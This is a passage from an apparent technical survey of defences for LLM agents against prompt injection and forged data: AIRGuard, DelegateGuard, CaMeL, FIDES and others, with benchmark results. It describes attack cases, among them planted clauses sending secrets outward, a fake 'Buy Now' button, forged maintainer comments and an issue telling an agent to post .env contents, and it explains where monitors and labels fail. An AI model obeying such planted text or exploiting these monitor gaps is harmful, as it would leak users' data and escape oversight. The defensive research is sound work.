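| Model | AgentTrap: attack success without → with AIRGuard | DTAP-150: attack success without → with AIRGuard | DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed without → with AIRGuard |
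|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

Most of the reduction in attack success came from enforcing the policy outside the model. When Qin and colleagues put the same policy into GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it, attack success on DTAP-150 fell only from 22% to 17%. Enforcement with AIRGuard reduced the share of harmless tasks completed on that benchmark by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two competing defences reduced it further, to 52% to 60% with ARGUS and 42% to 52% with MELON. On AgentTrap, AIRGuard's loss was at most four points.

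Some of AIRGuard's successes came from fairly blunt limits. In one AgentTrap case, a helper script for editing presentations would have inserted a hidden note. The agent's grant covered reading, writing and responding, but not running programs, so AIRGuard blocked the script from starting, and the agent reported that it could not complete the task. In another, AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading one of several purchasing files. The agent could still read the rest, including low-trust documents, but the missing file disrupted the attack and it failed. A grant that excludes running programs would also have stopped agentjacking, but a coding agent with that grant could not run the company's tests.

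These results depend on the grants, and Qin and colleagues do not explain in their experimental setup who set the authority for each task. Someone who knew the attack could easily have left out the one permission it needed when writing the grant. Seventeen attacks also got past AIRGuard on the two GPT models in AgentTrap, and in eleven of them it failed to recognize the decisive action as dangerous. Part of its protection therefore comes from judging risk, which is closer to detection than to authorization.

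### DelegateGuard

The finance agent in the invoice example received more authority than its task required. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of handover. In its main example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the lead agent delegates the formatting to a worker agent. A clause planted in the contract tells the worker to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting the summary.

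DelegateGuard gives each agent a capability, the kind of reference that Hardy favoured after the Tymshare incident, and ties it to a purpose. Tran-Truong and colleagues write the underlying grant as:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant and p is the purpose. L contains the labels of the data the agent may handle, O the permitted operations and S the permitted destinations. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether somebody has revoked the grant. The formatting worker may transform and transmit confidential clauses to format a contract summary, and its only permitted destination is the reply to the user. DelegateGuard denies the upload because the outside address is not in S.

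An agent can pass on part of its grant but cannot add to it. The new grant's purpose must fall within the original grant's purpose, and its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the original sets. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a worker that resumes after the user has cancelled the task cannot send anything.

The purpose restricts an agent less than the name "purpose-bound" suggests. In the prototype, the purpose is text, and DelegateGuard only checks that the purpose an agent states falls under the one in its grant. It cannot check whether the agent is acting for that purpose. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried attacks that manipulated the purpose text. All of them failed, but only because the limits on data and destinations still applied.

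In the basic test, two small open models read planted instructions and proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 runs. DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. As Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, any correct version would have done so, since each attack needed something outside the grant. A comparison with a fixed list of approved destinations is more useful. In five attacks the agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in five more it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten attacks, which the list had allowed.

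The researchers wrote the policies here too, as templates that turn each of five office tasks into a grant with a single legitimate destination. They also tested the effect of errors in the templates. With the narrowest grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside address, as an administrator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded against the same monitor. When they instead left out the permission to transmit, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 harmless tasks.

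### Leaks through a permitted channel

One of the five tasks is a code review involving an undisclosed vulnerability. The agent must post a comment in a repository where outsiders can read it. In a longer test in which agents exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal, DelegateGuard reduced the number of leaking workflows from 38 of 45 to 9, all of them code reviews.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot rule out leaks of secrets if it decides from the holder, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and history of the grant, and ignores a message's content and length. If a destination is both permitted and visible to the attacker, some message can carry a secret there with the monitor's approval.

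The monitor must permit some harmless message to that destination, or the agent could not do its job. If the secret replaces the text of that message and everything else stays the same, the monitor's inputs do not change. It must therefore permit this message too, and the attacker reads the secret.

Tran-Truong and colleagues then ran 84 attacks on three other tasks with visible destinations, and 36 succeeded. When they treated every permitted destination as internal, no leaks remained, because the attacker could no longer read what the agent sent.

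The proof holds the data labels fixed. In these attacks the agent declares the labels itself, so a misled agent can leave them off. If trusted software instead attached labels that stayed with the data, the monitor would block a secret whose label the grant did not include. The limit would still apply to secrets that the agent is allowed to send to that destination, such as details of the vulnerability under review.

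Checking the content instead can block legitimate work. A monitor that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five harmless tasks, in which the agent was supposed to send confidential material to the user or to an internal record. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of control and limiting content checks to destinations that outsiders can read.

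The proof is about leaking secrets, but similar reasoning applies to false data coming in. A monitor of this type would return the same result for the forged recommendation in the GitHub attack as for a real one.

### Writing the grant

In all of these designs, the hard part becomes deciding what the grant should allow. RAC assumes that some trusted system supplies the grant, and DelegateGuard relies on templates, which in a real deployment would draw on company policy and the user's confirmation. Software could also derive the grant from the user's request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that requests are often ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader grant than the user intended.

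Even when an agent is granted only the permissions its plan needs, those permissions can be too broad if the plan is bad. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to write a report from company records. One plan processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger set and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, but the task can be done without it. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has.

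An agent often cannot tell what access it needs until it has started exploring. Zhou and Zhang propose granting permission in stages, with limited access for exploration and a separate approval for anything further. Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules, similarly requires approval before anyone loosens them. But people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them mechanically. Surapani and colleagues advise saving requests for decisions that matter and showing the user the exact action, the data involved and the sources that influenced the action. This might not be enough for the GitHub attack if the model supplied the list of sources, because the model had mistaken the forged comment for a maintainer's.

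Several narrow permissions can together allow more than was intended. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. The same can happen when an agent repeats an order after a timeout without checking whether the first order went through. Checking the credentials would not reveal either problem. The agents need a shared record of what they have already spent or reserved.

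Information accumulates in the same way. An assistant with access to a calendar, a contact list and an inbox can combine them to infer a relationship that none of the three reveals on its own. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combining data this way among the main gaps in current research.

### Official guidance

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes demonstrating how companies can apply identity and authorization practices to agents using products already on the market, as Hogan Lovells explains in *Shaping the future of AI security*. The result would be a practical guide. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. That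 talk is scheduled for November, and its description still calls the project "planned".

NIST has published interim advice. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for a strong identity foundation. NIST says many of the challenges with agents have troubled identity systems for decades, and advises organizations to build on existing standards and good practice. Captain Compliance's summary, *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, lists shared credentials, tokens that never change and overly broad roles among the old problems. In October, NIST followed up with a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

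In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines meant to keep attackers from obtaining access tokens. The guidelines therefore address access-based attacks but not trust-based ones.

Guidance published in April 2026 by six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain addresses coarse permissions more directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, it warns against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and lists scope creep among the main risks. Following this advice would limit the damage a misled agent can do, regardless of what misled it.

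Organizations may not have the means to follow it closely. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that people and agents expect more detailed control than existing identity systems provide. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists agent identity standards among the remaining gaps. Task-scoped permission also requires a common way to describe what the user approved and for what purpose, in terms that a payment or mail service can enforce. Surapani and colleagues find that no such vocabulary is yet in wide use.

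## The case for limiting what untrusted data can influence

An agent with permission to pay invoices can pay a forged one, however narrow that permission is. Some researchers and companies would therefore restrict what text from untrusted sources can influence. They expect attackers to sometimes fool agents without anyone noticing, and want to limit the harm when that happens.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Early attackers could add a direct order to a Wikipedia article, and agents that visited the page would often obey it. Newer models are better at resisting such orders, so attackers have turned to social engineering, which fraudsters use to manipulate people. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that poses as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among ordinary office tasks, the email mentions that the recipient's AI assistant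 is fully authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

OpenAI argues that input classifiers usually miss attacks like this one, because catching them is as hard as "detecting a lie or misinformation" and the classifier often lacks the necessary context. Nothing in the restructuring email's wording shows that it is false. To recognize that, a reader would have to know whether the meeting took place and who runs the validation system. OpenAI gives no figures for how often classifiers miss such emails.

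The post compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position, and to build those.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source, which gives an attacker some influence over the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending information to a third party is a typical sink. A feature called Safe Url detects when the agent is about to send out something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so these limits are for the rest.

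The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar position. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why SQL injection can be fixed. Programmers can send a database its commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text and makes no such distinction. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that, unlike a classic confused deputy, it may never be completely fixed. He suggests that organizations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk consider not using a language model for the job.

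David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the agent can call, and to set limits in conventional software. He quotes a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. He also recommends monitoring, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failed tool calls may reveal them.

The rule resembles Biba's low-water mark policy and has the same drawback. An agent that reads a stranger's email would then have only a stranger's privileges, which are too few for most office work.

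### Separating planning from reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The simplest way to achieve this is to have the agent pick from a fixed list of actions and never read the results. A shop's chatbot built this way could send customers a link to their last order but could do little else.

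A more flexible agent writes its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send the day's schedule to their boss, John Doe, it plans to read the calendar and then email John. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says, because the email includes the calendar's contents.

The programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, proposed a stricter separation. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divides the agent into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The planning model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. To summarize an email, they work as follows:

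1. The planning model asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches it and stores the text under a name, such as $VAR1.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1, without seeing what it contains.
4. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The planning model asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. Willison allows one exception to the separation. When the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

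Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. The proposal also assumes that the user's request is safe, which fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting in malicious text.

### A payment in CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the two-model design when they introduced a system called CaMeL. The quarantined model cannot call tools, but it supplies values that the planning model uses in its tool calls. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism and explains the remedy in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

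Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a caterer's £400 deposit, using the account number in the caterer's latest email. An attacker has sent an email in the caterer's name with a different account number. In CaMeL, the planning model sees only the user's request, and it writes the plan as a short program. Simplified, the program might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("caterer")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
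send_money(recipient=account, amount=400)
```

An interpreter, a conventional program that runs the code line by line, then carries out the plan:

1. It fetches the email and attaches tags recording where the text came from and who may read it.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns the attacker's account number. The number comes from the email, so the interpreter gives it the email's tags.
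3. Before sending any money, it runs the rule for the payment tool. The rule examines the recipient, the amount and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

The attack does not change the plan, because the planning model wrote the three-line program without reading the email. Even if the email also contained an order to forward the user's inbox, the program would be the same. But the attacker has supplied the value in the third line, so an agent with two models and no tags would make the planned payment to the wrong account. In CaMeL, a rule that the recipient must come from a trusted source stops the payment or refers it to the user.

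The rule would do the same to a genuine request from the caterer, since that account number would also come from an email. A more practical rule might allow accounts the user has paid before, but someone would still have to check each new supplier's details.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend CaMeL to check the plan before it runs. They include a rule that suits this payment:

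AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan", so whenever the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data. The program above breaks this rule whatever the email contains, so CaMeLoT can reject the program before opening the email. It then describes the violation to the planning model, which can write a new plan, for instance one that includes an approval step. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a list of known accounts, can be checked only when the plan runs.

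These protections also depend on correct code. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's published software lost the tags when the quarantined model extracted a value in the second step above, so the attacker's account number would have passed as trusted. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. A stricter mode of CaMeL blocked all their agent data injections, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks in that mode.

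Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, also object that CaMeL trusts the user's request, as the two-model design does, and ignores side channels, which are indirect ways to learn a secret. They add that running two models takes extra time and computing power.

### FIDES

A CaMeL plan cannot change in response to what the agent reads. This rules out a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", because the agent has to read the list to know what the tasks are. Microsoft's FIDES gives the agent more choice. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it labels every piece of data in two ways. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent derives z from x and y, the labels combine:

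- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The agent's context also has labels, which combine the labels of everything in it. Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the context and the inputs to the tool are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is on the list of readers for its contents. Under the second rule, an attacker could still trigger a message, but it could reach only people already entitled to the information.

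With these rules alone, one stranger's email would make the whole context untrusted and bar the agent from consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by hiding any result that would change the context's labels. It stores the result as a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then:

- pass the variable to a tool without reading it
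- have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a restricted form
- open the variable and accept the new labels, along with the restrictions they bring

Restricting the form of an answer limits how much information an attacker can pass through it. A yes or no carries one bit, too little to hold an account number or an instruction, so an administrator may decide to let such answers influence consequential actions. However, an attacker sometimes needs only one bit. If the question is whether a stranger's code is safe to merge, a false "yes" can get malicious code merged.

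FIDES can also set different requirements for different inputs to a tool. For example, a policy for sending messages might require the recipient to come from trusted data but allow the text to come from a web search. This lets the agent send useful summaries of outside material, but it also lets false statements in that material reach the reader.

Costa and colleagues track data that passes directly from one step to the next, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent calls one tool for a large debt and another for a small one, anyone who sees the calls learns roughly how large the debt is. Closing this gap would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the agent might have read a secret, which they consider too restrictive.

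#### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets called ".env" and post its contents as a public comment. The planning model reads the report directly, and Microsoft assumes that it follows the instructions. The agent reads the file, which FIDES has labelled as private, so the context becomes private too. When the agent tries to post the comment, FIDES blocks the call because the comment would be public. If the report had contained instructions to overwrite a file instead, FIDES would have blocked that because the request came from untrusted text. Neither block requires any software to recognize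 the report as an attack.

A later post, Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, describes experimental support in GitHub's MCP server and in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The server labels everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private ones as private and trusted. One label covers a whole tool result.

Such broad labels are a poor fit for the forged maintainer comment in Choi and colleagues' demonstration. On a public project, a maintainer's advice and a stranger's forgery would both count as untrusted. A rule that untrusted text must not lead to a command would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from applying a genuine fix. If each field had its own label, the author's name could be trusted, because GitHub supplies it, while the comment's text remained untrusted. Conventional software could then use the real author field to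 pick out the maintainers' comments before any model read them. Microsoft wants to move to these finer labels.

### Random identifiers in ChatGPT Atlas

A much simpler method protects ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, from the attack in which a fake button in a product review leads the agent to click "Buy Now". The attacker must know the real button's identifier, which the vulnerable agents made predictable by numbering page elements in order.

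Atlas instead gives each element a random code, such as ref_4af2b1c9, when the agent runs. In web agents of this type, the software also keeps a table, hidden from the model, that links each code to its real element. The attacker has to write the review before the codes exist, so the code on the fake button will almost certainly match nothing in the table. The model may still mistake the fake button for a real one and request a click, but the click will not reach "Buy Now". If the attacker obtained the right code, the attack would work again.

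Choi and colleagues adapted the method to JSON. They added a random ending to every field name, so that "name" became "name_f7x9k2", and told the model to trust only fields with that ending. This version relies on the model following the instruction, whereas in the browser version the table determines what the agent clicks.

Random identifiers work only where data has named fields or numbered elements, so they can't protect free text such as Markdown, which Tenet used to format its false error report. They also do little against a fake entry in a list that the agent processes as a whole, such as an invented transaction in an account history that the agent adds up. They wouldn't help with the caterer's payment either, because the attacker's account number is in the body of the email, where the agent expects to find it.

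### Choosing the labels and writing the rules

Someone has to define every label and rule in CaMeL or FIDES. To connect a new MCP server to Microsoft's experimental labelling software, a developer must specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a rule for when the agent may call the tool. In a passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers acknowledge that writing and maintaining such rules burdens users. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's access controls, so he is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

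Forgetting to label a tool can be dangerous, because the Agent Framework treats results from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more work until developers had labelled everything. Software could also infer labels from the "read-only" and similar markings that MCP servers give their own tools, but only for servers the company already trusts.

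The right label is often unclear. An administrator might reasonably label Sentry's error reports as trusted, since they come from the company's own account. Agentjacking would then get past the integrity rules. If the administrator labels the reports as untrusted, FIDES can stop the attack, but an agent that has read any error report, real or false, will need approval before it can run the company's tests.

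Both choices are limited because a label records where data came from, not whether it is true. The caterer's real account number is untrusted even though it is correct, and a malicious command posted from a maintainer's stolen account comes from a trusted author.

### Labels that spread

Labels also tend to accumulate, a problem researchers call label creep or label explosion. A single untrusted paragraph makes everything derived from it untrusted, even when it had no real influence on the result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every piece of data can end up with every label, and then the labels no longer distinguish anything. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES flagged 94 of 140 test scenarios in which untrusted data had not reached the action.

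*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied whether better system design can prevent the problem. It simulated, without language models, teams of agents that share a task and pass data to each other. Some tool calls introduced a "sensitive" label, and an agent that received sensitive data kept the label from then on. The study measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or were made by an agent that already had it.

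With five agents and a task of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, routing data through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points compared with passing it directly between agents. Direct connections therefore helped, but their number grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and each is another channel to monitor. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None of these measures stopped the labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. Their simulation shows how far labels spread, but not how many real tasks would fail as a result.

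One way to remove unnecessary labels is to estimate which inputs contributed to a tool call and keep only the labels of those inputs, as *Sightline* (2026) does. On an agent using the small open model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%. But this weakens the main advantage of labels, which is that they don't depend on guesses, and an attacker can look for cases where the estimate is wrong. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless concludes that label creep can make agents unusable unless researchers find safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

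### Human approval

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, developers usually have the assistant ask the user. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft calls human review of risky actions the last line of defence. But an assistant that asks about everything saves little work, and Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. He later pointed out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

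Choi and colleagues' demonstrations reveal a different problem, which would affect even an attentive user. Several of the agents they fooled had asked for approval first:

- Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked, but its message did not say which element it would click or why. A click on "Buy Now" looked the same as any other.
- The coding agents asked before running the command from the forged comment. They also displayed the model's reasoning, which said that a maintainer had recommended the fix.
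- The coding agents asked again before merging the malicious code. This time the displayed reasoning relied on the forged review, so the merge appeared safe.

In the two coding attacks, the user checked the agent's decision against the agent's own mistaken account of the facts. A developer could have discovered the forgery by opening the GitHub page, but as Choi and colleagues observe, repeating the review by hand defeats the purpose of giving it to an agent.

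A more useful prompt would take its facts from software that the attacker's text cannot influence. OpenAI's Safe Url shows the user the actual information about to be sent. Microsoft's prototype can list the people who would gain access to a message, and Microsoft suggests that prompts also show where untrusted data came from. For the forged comment, a prompt could show the real author's username if the software kept a separate record of each comment's author. For the caterer's payment, it could show that the account number came from an email, but the user would still have to call the caterer to check the number.

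Labels can also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs, since it must ask only when a call breaks a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can avoid opening untrusted text unless the task requires it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, basic labelling reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without any loss of completed tasks. Prudentia reduced it by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with existing designs.

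Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten chores that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh chore in the email and the user overlooks it, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on harmless tasks and assumed users would grant them. Their results therefore measure how often an agent would interrupt a user, not how often the user would catch an attack.

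## Whether a misled agent looks different from one doing its job

Monitoring catches a misled agent only if the attack changes something the monitor records. In the earlier example, a developer tells a coding agent to apply a fix from a GitHub discussion if a maintainer recommends it. Whether a maintainer recommends a package or a stranger forges that recommendation, the agent fetches the discussion and installs the package with the same command.

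A monitor that receives only the agent's actions gets identical input from the two runs up to that point, so it must treat them alike. If it blocks the installation, the developer loses a genuine fix in one run, and if it allows it, the attack succeeds in the other. A more capable monitor would do no better, because its input does not include who wrote the recommendation.

Real attacks often leave other signs that security software can flag. The attacker's package may be only a day old, or it may read credential files when it runs. But these signs depend on the attacker's goal, and an agent that merges malicious code or pays the wrong account may produce neither.

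### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce in principle. He considered monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, as firewalls and operating systems' permission checks do. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do in other circumstances, so it has to judge each run by itself. Let Π be the set of a program's possible runs, σ a single run and P the rule. The monitor can enforce P only if some test p of single runs satisfies:

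P(Π) ⇔ p(σ) for every σ in Π

A violation must also show up after a finite number of steps, and no later step may undo it. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. To enforce this, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Access control is a safety property too, since a forbidden operation breaks the rule whatever happens in other runs. Basin et al. (2012) restate the result as a requirement that the sequence of actions be enough to determine whether a run complies.

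Rules about information flow don't meet the conditions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and then sends an outsider the word "yes". The message reveals something about the report only if the agent would have sent "no" had the report been different. The monitor can't check this because that other run never took place.

Schneider's result helps to separate three questions about a misled agent:

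- **Did a maintainer write the recommendation?** A monitor can answer this from a single run, provided it receives the real author's name from GitHub.
- **Did a stranger's text cause the agent to run the command?** This is a question about influence, and answering it means comparing the run with one in which the stranger wrote something else.
- **Is the account number in the caterer's email correct?** The agent's runs cannot settle this, however many of them the monitor compares.

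Schneider adds that monitors described as preventing information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless runs along with the forbidden flow. The extreme case is a monitor that blocks everything. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES also appear to enforce a stricter rule than necessary, since they restrict an action whenever untrusted data could have influenced it, whether or not it did.

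### Comparing runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a rule that applies to a program's runs as a group. An ordinary rule is a set of permitted runs, and a program complies if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, and a program complies if the set of all its runs is one of them. For example, a contract may require an average response time under one second across all runs. A slow run is allowed if the other runs are fast enough to keep the average under one second.

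One of their examples, observational determinism, concerns a user L who may not learn secrets:

For all runs t and t′: if t[0] =_L t′[0], then t ≈_L t′

Here t[0] is the starting state of run t. If two runs look the same to L at the start, they must continue to look the same to L, whatever secrets the program handles. Biba reversed secrecy rules to get integrity rules, and a similar change adapts this rule to agents. If two runs have the same user request and the same trusted data, the agent must take the same actions in both, whatever strangers have written.

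It takes a pair of runs to break this rule. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a rule of this type can be checked by running two copies of the program side by side and treating them as one larger program, which must satisfy an ordinary safety property. A monitor that can restart the agent with different input is therefore more powerful than one that can only watch. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for monitoring such rules in conventional systems.

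The comparison is harder with language models because a model may choose different actions on the same input. A difference between two runs therefore doesn't prove that a stranger's text caused it, and two matching runs don't rule out influence, because a third might differ. The larger difficulty is that useful agents are supposed to respond to outside data. For example, an agent that pays the caterer using an account number from an email breaks the adapted rule even when the number is correct.

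### Nine set-ups tested against forged data

Choi and colleagues compared defences on AgentDojo, whose 96 ordinary tasks involve simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts. They added 108 agent data injections, which make a model mistake an attacker's data for trusted data, and also ran 935 existing instruction injections. Every agent used GPT-5.2. The researchers judged whether an attack had succeeded by checking the agent's tool calls, the state of the accounts afterwards and the final answer.

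The instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against the undefended agent and at most 0.7% of the time with any defence. The data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the same undefended agent.

| Defence | Method | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Input classifier | 50.0% | |
| AlignmentCheck | Model judge | 45.4% | |
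| IsolateGPT | Plans before reading | 40.7% | |
| Random identifiers | Unpredictable field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, no rules | Separate planning and reading models | 25.0% | |
| CaMeL, normal mode | The same, with labels and rules | 23.1% | |
| Progent | Written rules for tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also labels indirect influence | 0% | 36.5% |

The input classifier detected none of the 108 data attacks. It flagged 326 of the instruction attacks, or 34.9%, so most of the protection against them came from GPT-5.2 itself. The rise from 49.1% to 50.0% is a difference of one attack and is probably due to chance.

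AlignmentCheck, the model judge, compares the agent's actions with the user's request. It allowed 94 of the data attacks and referred 14 to a human. Only one referral identified the injected data as the cause. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, which Choi and colleagues expect would lead a human reviewer to the wrong decision.

The judge receives the agent's whole context, including the forged record and the real punctuation around it. It therefore had the evidence that an action-only monitor lacks, so Schneider's limit does not explain this failure. The judge probably misread the record just as the agent did. The action also matched the user's request, which is what the judge was checking. Choi and colleagues suggest training or prompting judges to also check how the agent interpreted its data.

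IsolateGPT has one model plan the task and others carry out the steps. The attacks only needed to change the data passed between steps, not the plan. Choi and colleagues suspect that the small improvement came from the models that carried out the steps, which had a narrower job and may have paid closer attention to the expected structure of the results.

Progent did better because its rules sometimes restricted the value the attacker had forged, whether or not the agent was misled. It still let 24 attacks through. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to write complete rules, so a different set of rules might let through a noticeably different number.

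Even without rules, CaMeL halved the attack success rate by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. The 27 successful attacks fooled the quarantined model into extracting forged values for the planning model to use.

#### The labelling bug

CaMeL's normal mode should have stopped many of those 27 attacks, but it stopped only two more than the version without rules. The reason is the bug that Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers. The software drops a value's label when the quarantined model extracts it, so a rule against untrusted data doesn't block that value.

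This was a programming error rather than a general weakness of labelling, so the 23.1% figure is little evidence of how well a repaired normal mode would work. Choi and colleagues report no result for a repaired mode.

#### The cost of strict mode

Strict mode also labels values that untrusted data affected indirectly. For example, if the contents of an email determine which of two steps the agent takes, they can also affect the labels on later values. None of the 108 data attacks succeeded in this mode, but the agent completed only 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 83 without a defence.

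Part of this loss is expected, given Schneider's argument. The software cannot determine whether a stranger's text changed a particular step, so it restricts every step the text might have changed. Another part probably arises because CaMeL has to plan before reading anything. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL reduced task completion from 57.6% to 38.0% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a drop they attribute to planning without access to outside data.

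#### Random identifiers and deleted punctuation

Random identifiers kept task completion close to normal. When Choi and colleagues tested models without an agent, random field names cut the success rate of JSON attacks to between 0% and 3.0%. The 28.7% rate in the agent test is much higher because it includes attacks that add a fake entry to a list, which random names do little to stop.

They also tried deleting quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields before the model read them. In the tests without an agent, this worked about as well against JSON attacks as random field names did. But the share of harmless questions answered correctly fell from over 80% to between 67.9% and 72.3%, because deleting the characters also damaged web addresses and file paths.

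#### How far the comparison reaches

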